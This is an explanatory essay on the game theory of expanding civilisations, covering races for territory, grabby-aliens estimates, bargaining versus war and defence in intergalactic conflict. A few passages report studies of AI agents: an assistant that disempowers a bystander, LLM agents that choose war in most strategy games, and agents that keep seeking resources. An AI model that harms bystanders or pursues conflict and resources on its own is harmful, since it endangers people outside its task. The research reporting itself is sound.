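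In the simplest experiment by Shah and colleagues, two agents each control a pendulum, and an elastic cord joins the tips. Each agent tries to maximise its own empowerment. If one is much stronger, it tends to hold its pendulum upright and keep the other pendulum from rising. If they are about equally strong, both pendulums can end up upright, although each agent then usually has less empowerment than a dominant one would. When one agent was programmed to maximise the other's empowerment instead, the agent it helped could raise its pendulum in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

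Another experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents. Under the simulation's usual rules, the agents gradually align until they are all heading the same way, which leaves each with little control over its direction. Agents that sought empowerment split into two streams moving in opposite directions and kept more control. So when all the agents seek the same kind of power, one doesn't always end up dominating. But each agent chooses its next action assuming that the others will do nothing, so the experiments don't test whether an agent would hold back because it expected a response.

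Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, ask whether an AI that helps one person takes power away from someone else. Their assistant moves boxes around a 5×5 grid that contains a user and a bystander. Its objective is either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. In between 27% and 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the bystander had less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

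More capable assistants did not always do more harm to others. The most capable one could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. It disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts when it tried to infer the user's goal, but in only 27%, the lowest rate of all, when it maximised the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment-maximising one had already allowed for them in its plans.

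Another assistant maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved less as a result. In all these experiments, the bystander follows a fixed strategy and never learns to resist.

Other experiments use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, as competitors for a limited resource. Like the mining companies, these agents may do best if some hold back, but they have to work out which ones. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), LLM agents coordinated no better than simple baselines. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) identifies one cause. Agents given the same warning and reasoning in similar ways made the same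 choices, so congestion continued. In a related task, giving each agent its own random numbers reduced the group's losses to about what independent choices would have produced. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) finds that whether more sophisticated agents do better or worse as a group depends on the amount of the resource per agent.

Scarcity also affects agents unevenly. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use energy to do jobs that give them energy in return. When the experimenters cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but three small models remained active throughout. When the agents were cooperating, two of those three became more efficient after the cut, perhaps because a shorter list made good jobs easier to find.

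Agents in the same environment can also differ in how much they seek. In one simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents based on two older OpenAI models behaved differently. Those based on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and could not reproduce further, while those based on GPT-4o kept exploring.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) gives the clearest figures on conflict. It compares four models in a game that can end in war. War broke out in 65% of the baseline games, 81.3% of games with more actors, and 42.5% of games in which the agents could communicate. When the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. A known last period removes the threat of later retaliation, which can also make restraint less attractive in earlier periods.

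The four models differed greatly in how warlike they were to begin with, but changing the situation moved them all in the same direction. Across all four versions of the game, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war. For a Sonnet model from Anthropic, announcing the last round raised the rate by 100 percentage points, so it must have had no wars in the baseline. LLMs also learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about war and strategy, so they may repeat human patterns that an expander from another galaxy would not share.

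## Does expecting rivals make an expander take more or less?

Two expanders affect each other long before they can fight, because either can claim empty regions before the other reaches them. Suppose A and B start at opposite ends of the row of ten, and each claims one region per step. They meet in the middle with five regions each. If A waits two steps before starting, B takes regions 10 and 9, and A ends up with four regions to B's six. Without B, A could wait two steps and still claim all ten.

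B therefore limits what A can hold and makes A lose more by waiting. This gives A a reason to start sooner, although A ends up with less. It doesn't give A a reason to claim a region that isn't worth the resources needed to claim it, unless A would suffer from having B there or needs the region to reach other regions.

A rival also changes what happens to the regions A leaves unclaimed. If A stops after region 3, B takes the other seven. If A wanted some regions to stay wild, it could leave them alone in a universe without rivals, but with B in the row it might have to claim them to protect them.

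### How a head start moves the border

In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, the physicist S. Jay Olson works out this race in three dimensions. He assumes that both civilisations spread at the same constant speed, that whoever reaches a galaxy first owns it, and that neither wants to share or fight. Self-copying spacecraft would fill a galaxy much faster than they could travel to the next one, so he expects a thin border with few shared galaxies. His distances are "co-moving", meaning the expansion of space doesn't change them.

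If the civilisations start at the same time, the border is a flat plane halfway between them. If one starts earlier, the border curves around the latecomer. On the line between their starting points, it shifts towards the latecomer by half the distance the first civilisation covered before the other started. The same holds in the row of ten, where B's head start of two regions leaves A with one fewer.

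Olson then considers a young civilisation that sees another starting to expand and launches its own probes at once. If the other civilisation began 3 billion light years away and both spread at 90% of the speed of light, the other's frontier has already covered 2.7 billion light years by the time the newcomer sees it start. The two frontiers will meet 150 million light years from the newcomer's home. The table applies Olson's formulas to this case at several speeds, with volumes in cubic billions of light years.

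| Speed of both (share of light speed) | Distance from newcomer to border (million light years) | Newcomer's final volume if alone | Final volume with the rival | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,050 | 530 | 290 | 55% |
| 60% | 600 | 4,200 | 1,150 | 27% |
| 75% | 375 | 8,200 | 1,350 | 16% |
| 90% | 150 | 14,200 | 910 | 6% |
| 99% | 15 | 18,900 | 120 | 0.6% |

The newcomer does best if the practical speed limit is about 75% of the speed of light. It gains little from being farther from its rival, because a more distant rival has had longer to spread before its light arrives. At most speeds, the newcomer's final volume differs by less than a factor of two between a rival seen just outside our supercluster of galaxies and one seen 8 billion light years away.

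If two such rivals are each 3 billion light years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, the newcomer meets a border in every direction when the common speed is above 76% of the speed of light. If the rivals are on opposite sides of the sky, the common speed only has to be above 29%. Olson calls his results best cases because they assume that the newcomer sees its rivals as early as possible and that there are no others it has yet to see.

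His formulas also show how much more a civilisation loses by waiting if it has a rival. At 90% of the speed of light, a lone civilisation that delays by a million years loses about 0.02% of its final volume, because the expansion of space carries some galaxies out of range. With the rival from the table, it loses about 0.3%. The volume lost is similar in both cases, but it is a much larger share with a rival because the final volume is far smaller. Spending a thousand years improving the probes would lose it about 0.0003%. The race is therefore a reason not to wait for hundreds of millions of years, but a weak reason to launch before the plans are ready.

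### How many rivals might there be?

Olson's calculation starts with a rival that the newcomer can see. Hanson, Martin, McCarter and Paulson estimate how many "grabby" civilisations there are and when they would meet, using the model they developed in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. The model's three parameters are the speed at which grabby civilisations spread, how often they appear, and how steeply their rate of appearance rises over time.

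The last of these comes from the idea that evolution must pass through several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to T<sup>n</sup>. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Most advanced life should then appear much later than we did, on planets whose stars last far longer than the Sun. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that grabby civilisations will eventually fill the universe and leave no room for newcomers, so any civilisation in empty space must have appeared early.

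They treat our own date as a typical starting date for a grabby civilisation, and from this estimate that roughly one appears per million galaxies. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the simulated meeting times runs from 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. With 12 hard steps and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light, the range is 0.2 to 0.9 billion years.

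On these figures, rivals would limit an expander to a tiny fraction of the roughly 20 billion galaxies that Ord thinks we could still affect. The estimates of final size assume that civilisations stop where they meet and keep what they have. Apart from that assumption, Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilisations would fight or keep peaceful borders.

The model also doesn't assume that anyone wants to expand for its own sake. Hanson and his co-authors argue from selection. On Earth, species, cultures and organisations have tended to spread into empty territory when they could, and those that did left more successors. In their view, individual motives are "mostly irrelevant" to such effects. They accept that perhaps only a tiny share of civilisations would ever expand in this way. A grabby civilisation doesn't need a single government either. In a talk recorded in Foresight Institute's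 *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens*, Hanson answers a question about communication delays by explaining that "civilization" in the model implies nothing about coherence or governance.

We therefore can't use the model to judge whether expansion is the best choice. A civilisation that stops early is not grabby by definition, so the model doesn't include it among the competing civilisations. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) assumes a motive by defining an expanding civilisation as one with the instrumental goal of controlling as many resources as possible. It would be circular to use either model as evidence that rational agents take everything they can.

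A few unrestrained civilisations may be enough to fill the universe. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models waves of self-spreading technology without assuming hard steps in evolution, partly because Mills and colleagues challenged them in 2025. In the model, each galaxy has a small, constant chance of starting a wave. If waves travel at 10% of the speed of light and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half of all galaxies would be full by now even if only one in a million had started a wave. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) adds that a single actor with the right spacecraft could release such a wave. Space could therefore fill even if most civilisations, and most people within each one, held back.

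We can't conclude that rivals are out there, because the answer depends on how we reason from our own existence. Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, reached opposite answers using two approaches. The first favours hypotheses under which more observers like us exist, and it left Cook almost certain that our descendants could meet many grabby civilisations. The second treats us as a random sample from all observers in civilisations that have not yet expanded. Hanson and colleagues implicitly used this second approach, but in Cook's analysis it gives about an 85% chance that there are no grabby civilisations within reach. That result depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. Hanson disputed the critique. Cook conceded that one of his starting assumptions about the number of hard steps had been naive, but stood by his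 main objection.

How much rivals limit an expander varies widely. In one of Cook's scenarios, an expander from Earth gets about 0.1% of the volume it could influence. In another, where rivals are much rarer, it gets 31%, about half of what it could have reached alone.

### Competition at the frontier

So far, every expander has travelled at the same fixed speed. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) lets colonists choose how fast to travel and how long to stay at each stop. In his model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, use local resources to grow, and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever lands first.

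Suppose a colony can build 1,000 seeds, and 100 of them survive the journey at a comfortable pace. The number of colonies then grows a hundredfold in each generation. Some colonists might launch sooner or fly faster, though they would lose more seeds. If 20 of their 1,000 seeds survive, they still multiply, and they pull ahead of everyone else. Their descendants can then be overtaken by colonists who accept even heavier losses. The process stops only when nobody can go faster without dying out. Hanson proves that at a stable frontier, on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another.

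Colonists at the frontier therefore put nearly all their growth into speed. They have no use for resources that take a long time to extract, such as most of a star's light or mass. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry to catch up instead of building stable civilisations where they are.

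By contrast, the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's regional model has all the time it needs to strip a region of useful energy. Under frontier competition, settlers may reach far more regions while using much less of each one. Slower colonists could come later for the rest, but Hanson calculates that a second wave from the same origin would reach less than half the volume of the first if it travelled at less than 79% of the first wave's speed.

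Even the fastest colonists don't always leave at the first opportunity. If seeds face a constant risk of destruction per unit of distance, colonists at the frontier wait until growth at their current oasis starts to slow down. Leaving earlier would give up growth that could have produced more or better seeds. Hanson suggests that settlers with these preferences would not leave our solar system until economic growth had stopped speeding up.

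His argument rests on selection, so he assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to follow their own strategies, and that the wave has been spreading for a long time. If a civilisation could copy one goal exactly into every probe, no faster lineage would arise to overtake the others. It could tell all its colonies to travel economically, but only at the start, because distant colonies may never hear from home again. Hanson leaves coordination and property rights among colonies to future work, and he doesn't model a collision with a wave from another civilisation. Such a collision could stop selection before it had gone very far.

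### When speed wastes more than it secures

Two separate expanders could waste resources even without selection among their colonies, as the row of ten regions shows. Suppose each can travel 50% faster by spending 0.2 on each region it claims instead of 0.1. If only one speeds up, it gets six regions and the other gets four. If they travel at the same speed, each gets five. The table gives A's net gain, followed by B's.

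| | B travels slowly | B travels fast |
|---|---|---|
| A travels slowly | 4.5, 4.5 | 3.6, 4.8 |
| A travels fast | 4.8, 3.6 | 4, 4 |

Travelling fast is the best response for both A and B, whatever the other does. Both therefore travel fast and get 4 each, although they would have got 4.5 each if both had travelled slowly. The extra spending gains neither of them any territory, because the border is still in the middle. If A were alone, it would travel slowly and net 9, instead of the 8 it would net by travelling fast.

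Whether the two expanders race depends on how many resources a fast claim uses. If it uses less than 0.25 per region, both race. Above 0.28, neither does, because the extra region is no longer worth the resources. Between those values, each races only if it expects the other to, so if they could agree to travel slowly, neither would have a reason to break the agreement.

Whether speed is wasteful depends largely on which engines are possible. A probe needs fuel to slow down at its destination. According to *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a fusion-powered probe with a 30-gram payload would need a launch mass of about 13.6 tonnes to stop from 80% of the speed of light. To stop from 99%, it would need over a billion tonnes, nearly 100 million times as much. That increase in speed would less than double the volume a lone expander could reach. With antimatter as fuel, the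 same increase in speed raises the launch mass only from 0.2 to 3.2 kilograms.

An expander may also have to choose between leaving now and developing a faster probe. *To reduce astronomical waste*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests taking one's time and then going very fast. By Olson's figures, a lone expander could wait about 180 million years to raise its speed from 90% to 91% of the speed of light and still reach as much space. But if the rival from the earlier table is approaching at 90%, waiting that long for the faster probe would move the border from 150 million to about 70 million light years from home, ignoring the expansion of space.

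The LessWrong discussion includes a similar objection, that others will have taken the space nearby and might block later probes. Another possibility raised there is that an expander launches early and then copies faster technology from those who stayed behind to develop it. If everyone expected this, fewer would do the research, and all might travel more slowly than they could have.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, describes a way to combine the two plans. An expander can settle nearby space slowly and use the resources it gains to send faster probes much farther. He also finds that if two groups of the same species race for the universe and can see each other's resources, the richer group takes everything before the poorer one can. The poorer group would then gain nothing by putting more resources into speed, unless doing so let it overtake its rival.

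### Rivals who are too far away to meet

A distant rival does not affect the race if it can never reach any region that the expander could. According to Olson's formulas, two civilisations that start expanding today at 90% of the speed of light will never meet if they are more than about 30 billion light years apart. Slower travel reduces this distance. If a newcomer sees a rival begin 3 billion light years away and both travel at less than about 8% of the speed of light, the expansion of space prevents their frontiers from ever meeting, even though each civilisation can see the other.

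Such an expander faces the single-agent problem again, as long as it cares only about what it can reach and its choices have no bearing on what distant agents do. It still has reason to claim every region worth the resources required, and the expansion of space still sets a deadline. But it no longer gains by using extra resources to arrive before someone else.

An expander may not know whether it is in this position. In the example with fast and slow travel, A loses 1 by travelling fast if B doesn't exist and gains 0.4 if B exists and is also fast. Travelling fast is therefore worthwhile only if A thinks B is more than about 71% likely to exist. With these payoffs, A would travel slowly if it accepted Cook's 85% chance of having no rivals within reach, and fast if it accepted the argument that rivals are almost certain.

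An expander that is certain it will never meet another civilisation may still face a race, because the frontier Hanson describes can arise within a single civilisation if its colonies are free to compete with each other.

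## When is a border better than a war?

When two expanding frontiers meet, neither expander can claim another region without taking it from the other. They can settle on a border or fight. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so some division of the regions should leave both better off than a war would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states ever fail to find such a division. His analysis applies to any two parties that can take things from each other by force, as long as each acts as a single decision-maker. An expander whose colonies are too far away to receive orders might not meet that condition.

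### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B fight over the row of ten regions. The winner takes all ten, and the war uses up resources worth two regions on each side. If the odds are even, A can expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 from fighting, and so can B. A therefore prefers any border that gives it more than three regions, and B prefers any border that gives A fewer than seven. Fearon calls the divisions between these limits the *bargaining range*.

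If A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cause A and B losses worth the shares c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> of everything at stake, then both sides prefer a peaceful division that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, so it exists whenever war causes losses and the two sides agree about the odds. The losses are measured relative to the stakes, so the same physical damage leaves less room for a bargain if both sides care intensely about each extra region.

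Risk aversion widens the range. If A's utility is the square root of the number of regions it holds, an even chance of ten regions or none is worth only as much to A as 2.5 regions for certain, even if fighting consumes no resources. Unlike in the regional model, risk aversion here gives an expander a reason to accept a smaller territory.

### Strength still moves the border

The range shifts with the odds. The table keeps the cost of war at 2 for each side.

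| A's chance of winning | A's expected result from war | B's expected result from war | Regions for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 to 7 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1 | 5 to 9 |
| 0.9 | 7 | −1 | 7 to 10 |

If A has a 0.9 chance of winning, it would rather fight than accept an equal border, and B would rather surrender everything than fight. Agreeing on borders therefore doesn't end the incentive to gain power. If A raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9 before talks begin, the minimum it will accept rises by four regions, even if there is no war.

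The range also doesn't determine exactly where the border falls. In Fearon's simplest model, A makes a final demand and B can only accept it or fight. At even odds, A demands just under seven regions. B accepts slightly more than three, which is barely better than what it could expect from a war, and A gets nearly everything the two save by not fighting.

### How much would each side spend on weapons?

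A and B can influence the odds by arming. Economists represent this with a *contest success function*, which converts each side's spending on weapons into a chance of winning. In the form that Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe as the most common, A's chance is

F<sub>A</sub><sup>m</sup> / (F<sub>A</sub><sup>m</sup> + F<sub>B</sub><sup>m</sup>)

Here F is each side's spending, and m measures how decisive a spending advantage is. If A spends twice as much as B, A wins two times in three when m is 1 and eight times in nine when m is 3.

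*Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a university lecture, analyses the case where m is 1 and the prize is separate from what the two sides already own. Each side spends a quarter of the prize's value on weapons, or 2.5 for a prize of ten regions. The odds are even, as they would be if both had spent much less. If A and B agree on an equal border, they avoid the destruction of a war, but each still nets only 2.5 after its spending on weapons. Neither can safely disarm alone, because even a tiny force would win everything against an unarmed rival.

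Each side spends this amount however rich it is, unless the poorer side has less than that. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) explains why poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones. In its model, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting, and the fighting determines how they share their combined output. The poorer side has more reason to fight, so it puts a larger share of its resources into fighting.

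Heley (2022) sets out the equations under the same title. Suppose A has 8 units of resources, B has 4, each unit that goes into production yields 1, and m is 1. Both do best by spending 3 on fighting, which is three eighths of A's resources but three quarters of B's. B spends a larger share because most of the output comes from A. A produces 5 and B produces 1, and they split the total equally, so each ends up with 3. If each had put all its resources into production and kept the output, A would have had 8 and B would have had 4.

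The richer side does better if conflict is decisive enough. When m is 5, B puts all its resources into fighting and still gets only about 0.95, while A gets about 2.3, a larger lead than the two-to-one advantage A started with. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox.

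An expander with a small territory is therefore not necessarily easy prey for a large one, but this depends on the contest success function. In an earlier paper, Hirshleifer compared functions based on the ratio of the two sides' spending with functions based on the difference. In one difference-based function, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e<sup>−k(F<sub>A</sub> − F<sub>B</sub>)</sup>), where k measures how effective weapons are. An unarmed side then still has some chance of winning, so complete disarmament can be stable. With ten regions at stake, neither side gains by arming first if k is below 0.4. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of any contest success function, even for wars on Earth, so nobody can say which kind would describe a war between galaxies.

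### What each side hides

If there is always a division that is better than war, rational expanders would fight only if something kept them from agreeing on it. One such obstacle is that each knows things about itself that the other doesn't.

Suppose the odds are even and A is about to make a final demand, but A doesn't know how much a war would harm B. If the harm would be 2, B will accept three regions. If it would be only 1, B will hold out for four. A can demand six and be sure of peace, or it can demand seven and risk a war, from which it expects 3. If t is the probability that B will hold out for four, demanding seven is worth 7(1 − t) + 3t, or 7 − 4t. This is more than 6 if t is less than a quarter, in which case A does best by demanding seven and risking a war that neither side wants.

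Asking B doesn't help, because B gets more territory by claiming to be tough whether it is or not. In Fearon's example, the crisis of July 1914, Russian ministers warned that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders had expected them to bluster and took little notice. A warning is more convincing if it comes with an action that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising an army, but such actions can make war more likely.

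The two sides may also disagree about who would win. If each thinks its own chance is above 0.7, each expects more than 5 from fighting, and no division of ten regions can satisfy both. Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information would agree about the odds, so they could settle the disagreement by sharing what they know. But sharing military secrets can make them useless. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan of attack, but explaining the plan to the Russians would have helped them counter it.

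Expanders would probably find this problem harder than states do. A's information about B may be millions of years old, and an inspector would take even longer to go and return. But A could infer a lot about B from its size and the laws of physics, particularly if both have already invented everything worth inventing.

Missing information is also a poor explanation for some wars. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) notes that in the standard models, if a state knew exactly what its opponent would accept, it would always rather make concessions than fight. Yet Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Long civil wars also continue after both sides have had years to learn each other's strength. In such cases, the problem may be that neither side can trust the other to keep an agreement.

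### Prizes that cannot be shared

Some prizes are hard to divide. Two civilisations might both want sole control of the giant black hole at the centre of a galaxy, for example. Fearon accepts that this could lead to war but doubts that it often does. The side that gives way could receive something else in return, or the two could take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate building contracts.

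Powell goes further and argues that indivisible prizes don't explain war at all. Suppose the black hole is worth 10, each side is equally likely to win a war, and fighting would destroy resources worth 2 on each side. Each side can then expect 3 from war, but 5 from tossing a coin for the black hole. The same reasoning applies to expanders that enjoy gambling, since a coin toss offers the same gamble without the destruction. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still expect 3 from fighting, so it has no reason to respect the result. It would accept the result if fighting destroyed resources worth more than 5 on each side, because war would then be worth less than nothing.

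### When power is about to shift

A promise to respect a border is especially hard to believe if the side making it is growing stronger. Suppose the odds are even now, but A will later have a 0.9 chance of winning and will then make the final demand. B would then expect −1 from a war, so it would give way if A demanded all ten regions. B can therefore expect nothing if it waits, but 3 if it fights now. A might offer B seven regions today, but B knows that A will take them back as soon as it can. Unless B would gain at least 3 from using them in the meantime, it attacks. Both would do better if A could bind itself to leave B four regions permanently.

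In Fearon's analysis, B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear invasion. Patience strengthens this motive, because his full model assumes that each side suffers the losses of war once, while the winner benefits from the territory in every later period. If B cares enough about the distant future, almost any lasting rise in A's chance of winning gives B a reason to attack.

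Powell's version is less gloomy. He assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction d of the territory's value and that the declining side, B, makes the offers. If A's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ and both sides are very patient, B attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If a war would destroy 40% of the ten regions' value and A's chance of winning is about to rise by 0.4, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.4, so B doesn't attack. B can wait, offer A 5.4 regions, which is all A could expect from fighting, and keep 4.6. Fighting now would give B only 3. But if war would destroy 10%, the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.1, so B attacks. Whether a rising neighbour provokes a war depends on how destructive war is and on who can make the final offer.

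Territory can cause a shift in power as well as result from one. If A can use each region it gains to build more weapons, a small concession today weakens B in the next negotiation. Powell shows that this mechanism can make bargaining over such places fail, and gives the example of Czechoslovakia in the 1938 crisis. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that parties who care about the future may choose war if winning would improve their position for a long time. This applies strongly to expanders, whose goals may extend over billions of years.

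Guarding a border also uses resources. Suppose A and B hold five regions each, but each must spend the equivalent of 2.5 regions on defence over the border's lifetime. Peace is worth 2.5 to each. If the winner of a war would no longer need defences, fighting is worth 3 to each, so both prefer to fight. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war because it can occur even if the balance of power never changes.

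### The advantage of striking first

Fearon argues that if attacking first brings a large advantage, two states are like a pair of gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a fair gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't make them trustworthy, because a successful shot ends the relationship.

If whoever attacks first has a 0.8 chance of winning, an attack is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 regions. A border is stable only if it gives each side at least that much, which would take twelve regions, and there are only ten. If the attacker's chance is only 0.3, an attack is worth one region, and every border that leaves each side more than one region is stable. At 0.2, an attack is worth nothing, so even a very unequal border can last.

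Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed this advantage was large, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before the crisis. He thinks the advantage mainly makes other problems more dangerous by leaving fewer stable borders to choose from.

A defender's advantage can also reduce spending on weapons. In the lecture's model, if each unit A spends on defending the ten regions is as effective as four units of B's spending, each side spends 1.6 instead of 2.5. A wins four times in five and nets 6.4, while B nets 0.4. The prospects for peaceful borders in space therefore depend heavily on whether attacking a civilisation is easier than defending one.

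### Attacking another galaxy

The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that war between galaxies strongly favours the defender. He imagines two equally advanced civilisations, one filling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Each can use most of the energy in its galaxy, and neither can break the known laws of physics. He considers three ways to attack.

*Lasers* arrive without warning, because nothing can travel ahead of the light. Millidge estimates that a galaxy's combined lasers could deliver 10<sup>35</sup> watts, enough to break the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. The attacker has to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit after such a delay, but a space habitat can dodge without knowing that anyone has fired.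 If it changes its speed by one metre per second, after five million years it could be about 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance from its expected position.

*Relativistic projectiles*, which travel at close to the speed of light, can look for targets as they approach and steer towards them. However, they arrive after the light from their launch. If a projectile travelled at 90% of the speed of light, a defender who saw the launch would have about 280,000 years to prepare. The defender would only have to blind the projectile or push it slightly off course, because a projectile that misses will almost certainly hit nothing else.

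Invasion ships have to slow down, either by burning fuel they carry or by using some other brake. Millidge expects either method to make them visible for thousands of years. They then face an enemy with a whole galaxy's industry, while their own reinforcements are millions of years away.

Millidge concludes that a well-prepared civilisation could defend itself using far less energy than an attacker would need. Conquest would usually use up more than it gained, so even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy. But to prepare this well, a civilisation would have to spread its people and machines among billions of moving habitats, keep hidden reserves and watch the space around its galaxy. Scattering its computers would also slow communication between them, which might prevent the civilisation from building the largest and fastest minds.

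He makes exceptions for civilisations that are young or careless. One that still depends on planets, or on collectors around stars, could lose almost everything in a surprise attack. He also thinks the defender's advantage is much smaller between neighbouring solar systems, where aiming delays last years instead of millions of years. Short wars might therefore break out when two groups of settlers reach the same galaxy at about the same time. An attacker that hated its neighbour might also fight even if it expected to lose more than it gained.

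### Does the physics hold up?

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review, raises nine objections to Millidge's argument but accepts that the defender probably wins. Its most important objection is that laser beams spread. Millidge thinks mirrors or arrays thousands of kilometres across could focus a beam on a spot a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy. According to the review, the array would have to span 100 to 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

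Both figures seem to be wrong. Millidge himself calculates that a telescope would need to be about 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to make out a detail one kilometre wide in Andromeda. The same optics apply to a laser, so a spot 300 kilometres wide needs an array about a third of that distance across, or roughly 50 million kilometres. This is far more than Millidge's estimate and far less than the review's.

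The error makes less difference to planets than it might seem. An array 3,000 kilometres across would spread its beam over about 5 million kilometres, but a beam that wide carrying 10<sup>35</sup> watts would still destroy the Earth within minutes. The wider beam would not solve the attacker's problem if the defenders had dispersed. At 10<sup>35</sup> watts, it would take more than two million years to cover the whole face of a galaxy 100,000 light years wide with about as much energy per square metre as a day of sunlight on Earth.

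The review also argues that deflecting projectiles is harder than Millidge suggests. To push a million-tonne projectile 100 kilometres off course in the last hour or so, a defender would need about 10<sup>20</sup> joules. At 90% of the speed of light, the projectile carries about 10<sup>26</sup> joules, so the attacker has still used about a million times as much energy. The defender's advantage could shrink if the projectile split into many small pieces or travelled with decoys, because the defender would have to find and deflect every dangerous piece.

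Another objection is that black holes would make poor shields. Millidge suggests hiding important machines behind them, but according to the review, gravity bends light around a black hole and can focus it on the far side. Dispersed habitats also give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones using the same amount of energy, so an enemy may still know they are there. They are safer because they are hard to aim at.

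The most serious problem is the assumption that the two civilisations are equal. The review considers unequal rivals more likely, and the grabby aliens model supports this, since civilisations in it start at very different times. An older civilisation might control thousands of galaxies when it meets a newcomer that has only a few. The older one could lose far more energy than the defender in every exchange and still win. It is less clear that it would gain anything, because a few more galaxies might not be worth the effort.

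The philosopher Anders Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion about distance in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*. He expects defenders to have the advantage on the largest scales, where the expansion of space separates the two sides, but not in Earth orbit, where everything is close together and moving fast. The advantage might switch back and forth at distances in between. He also describes a civilisation that cares only about preventing suffering and has a neighbour that causes a lot of it. Such a civilisation might want to take its neighbour's resources even if it had no use for them.

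In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, Sandberg lists conditions that could prevent war in space, including a defender's advantage, similar technology, flat borders and "scorched earth" strategies, in which defenders destroy whatever they are about to lose. Suppose A and B hold five regions each, A has a 0.9 chance of winning a war, and A loses the equivalent of two regions by fighting. Attacking is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 to A, more than the 5 it already has. If B would destroy its own five regions before losing them, attacking is worth only 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so A doesn't attack, provided it believes that B would do this.

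If Millidge is broadly right, mature civilisations will keep most of what they settle. This removes much of the reason to conquer a neighbour but makes it more valuable to reach empty galaxies first. It also suggests that the most dangerous time is soon after two frontiers meet, when the colonies there are young and the race to expand may have left them with few defences. But the opposing colonies are just as young, and the older galaxies behind both frontiers are much harder to attack.

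### How a border gets chosen

At even odds, A and B would both accept any border that gives A between three and seven regions. Each wants as many regions as possible, so they could still end up fighting over which border to choose.

Many animals face a similar problem. In *Grounds for Hope*, Toft summarises research with Dominic Johnson on why territorial behaviour has evolved independently in so many species. They argue that, under certain conditions, territorial behaviour is the best strategy in the *hawk-dove game*, a standard model of animal conflict in which each contestant either fights or gives way.

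For example, suppose A and B both arrive at a galaxy worth 4 to each. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both give way, they share the galaxy and get 2 each. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers damage worth 6, so each expects 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1.

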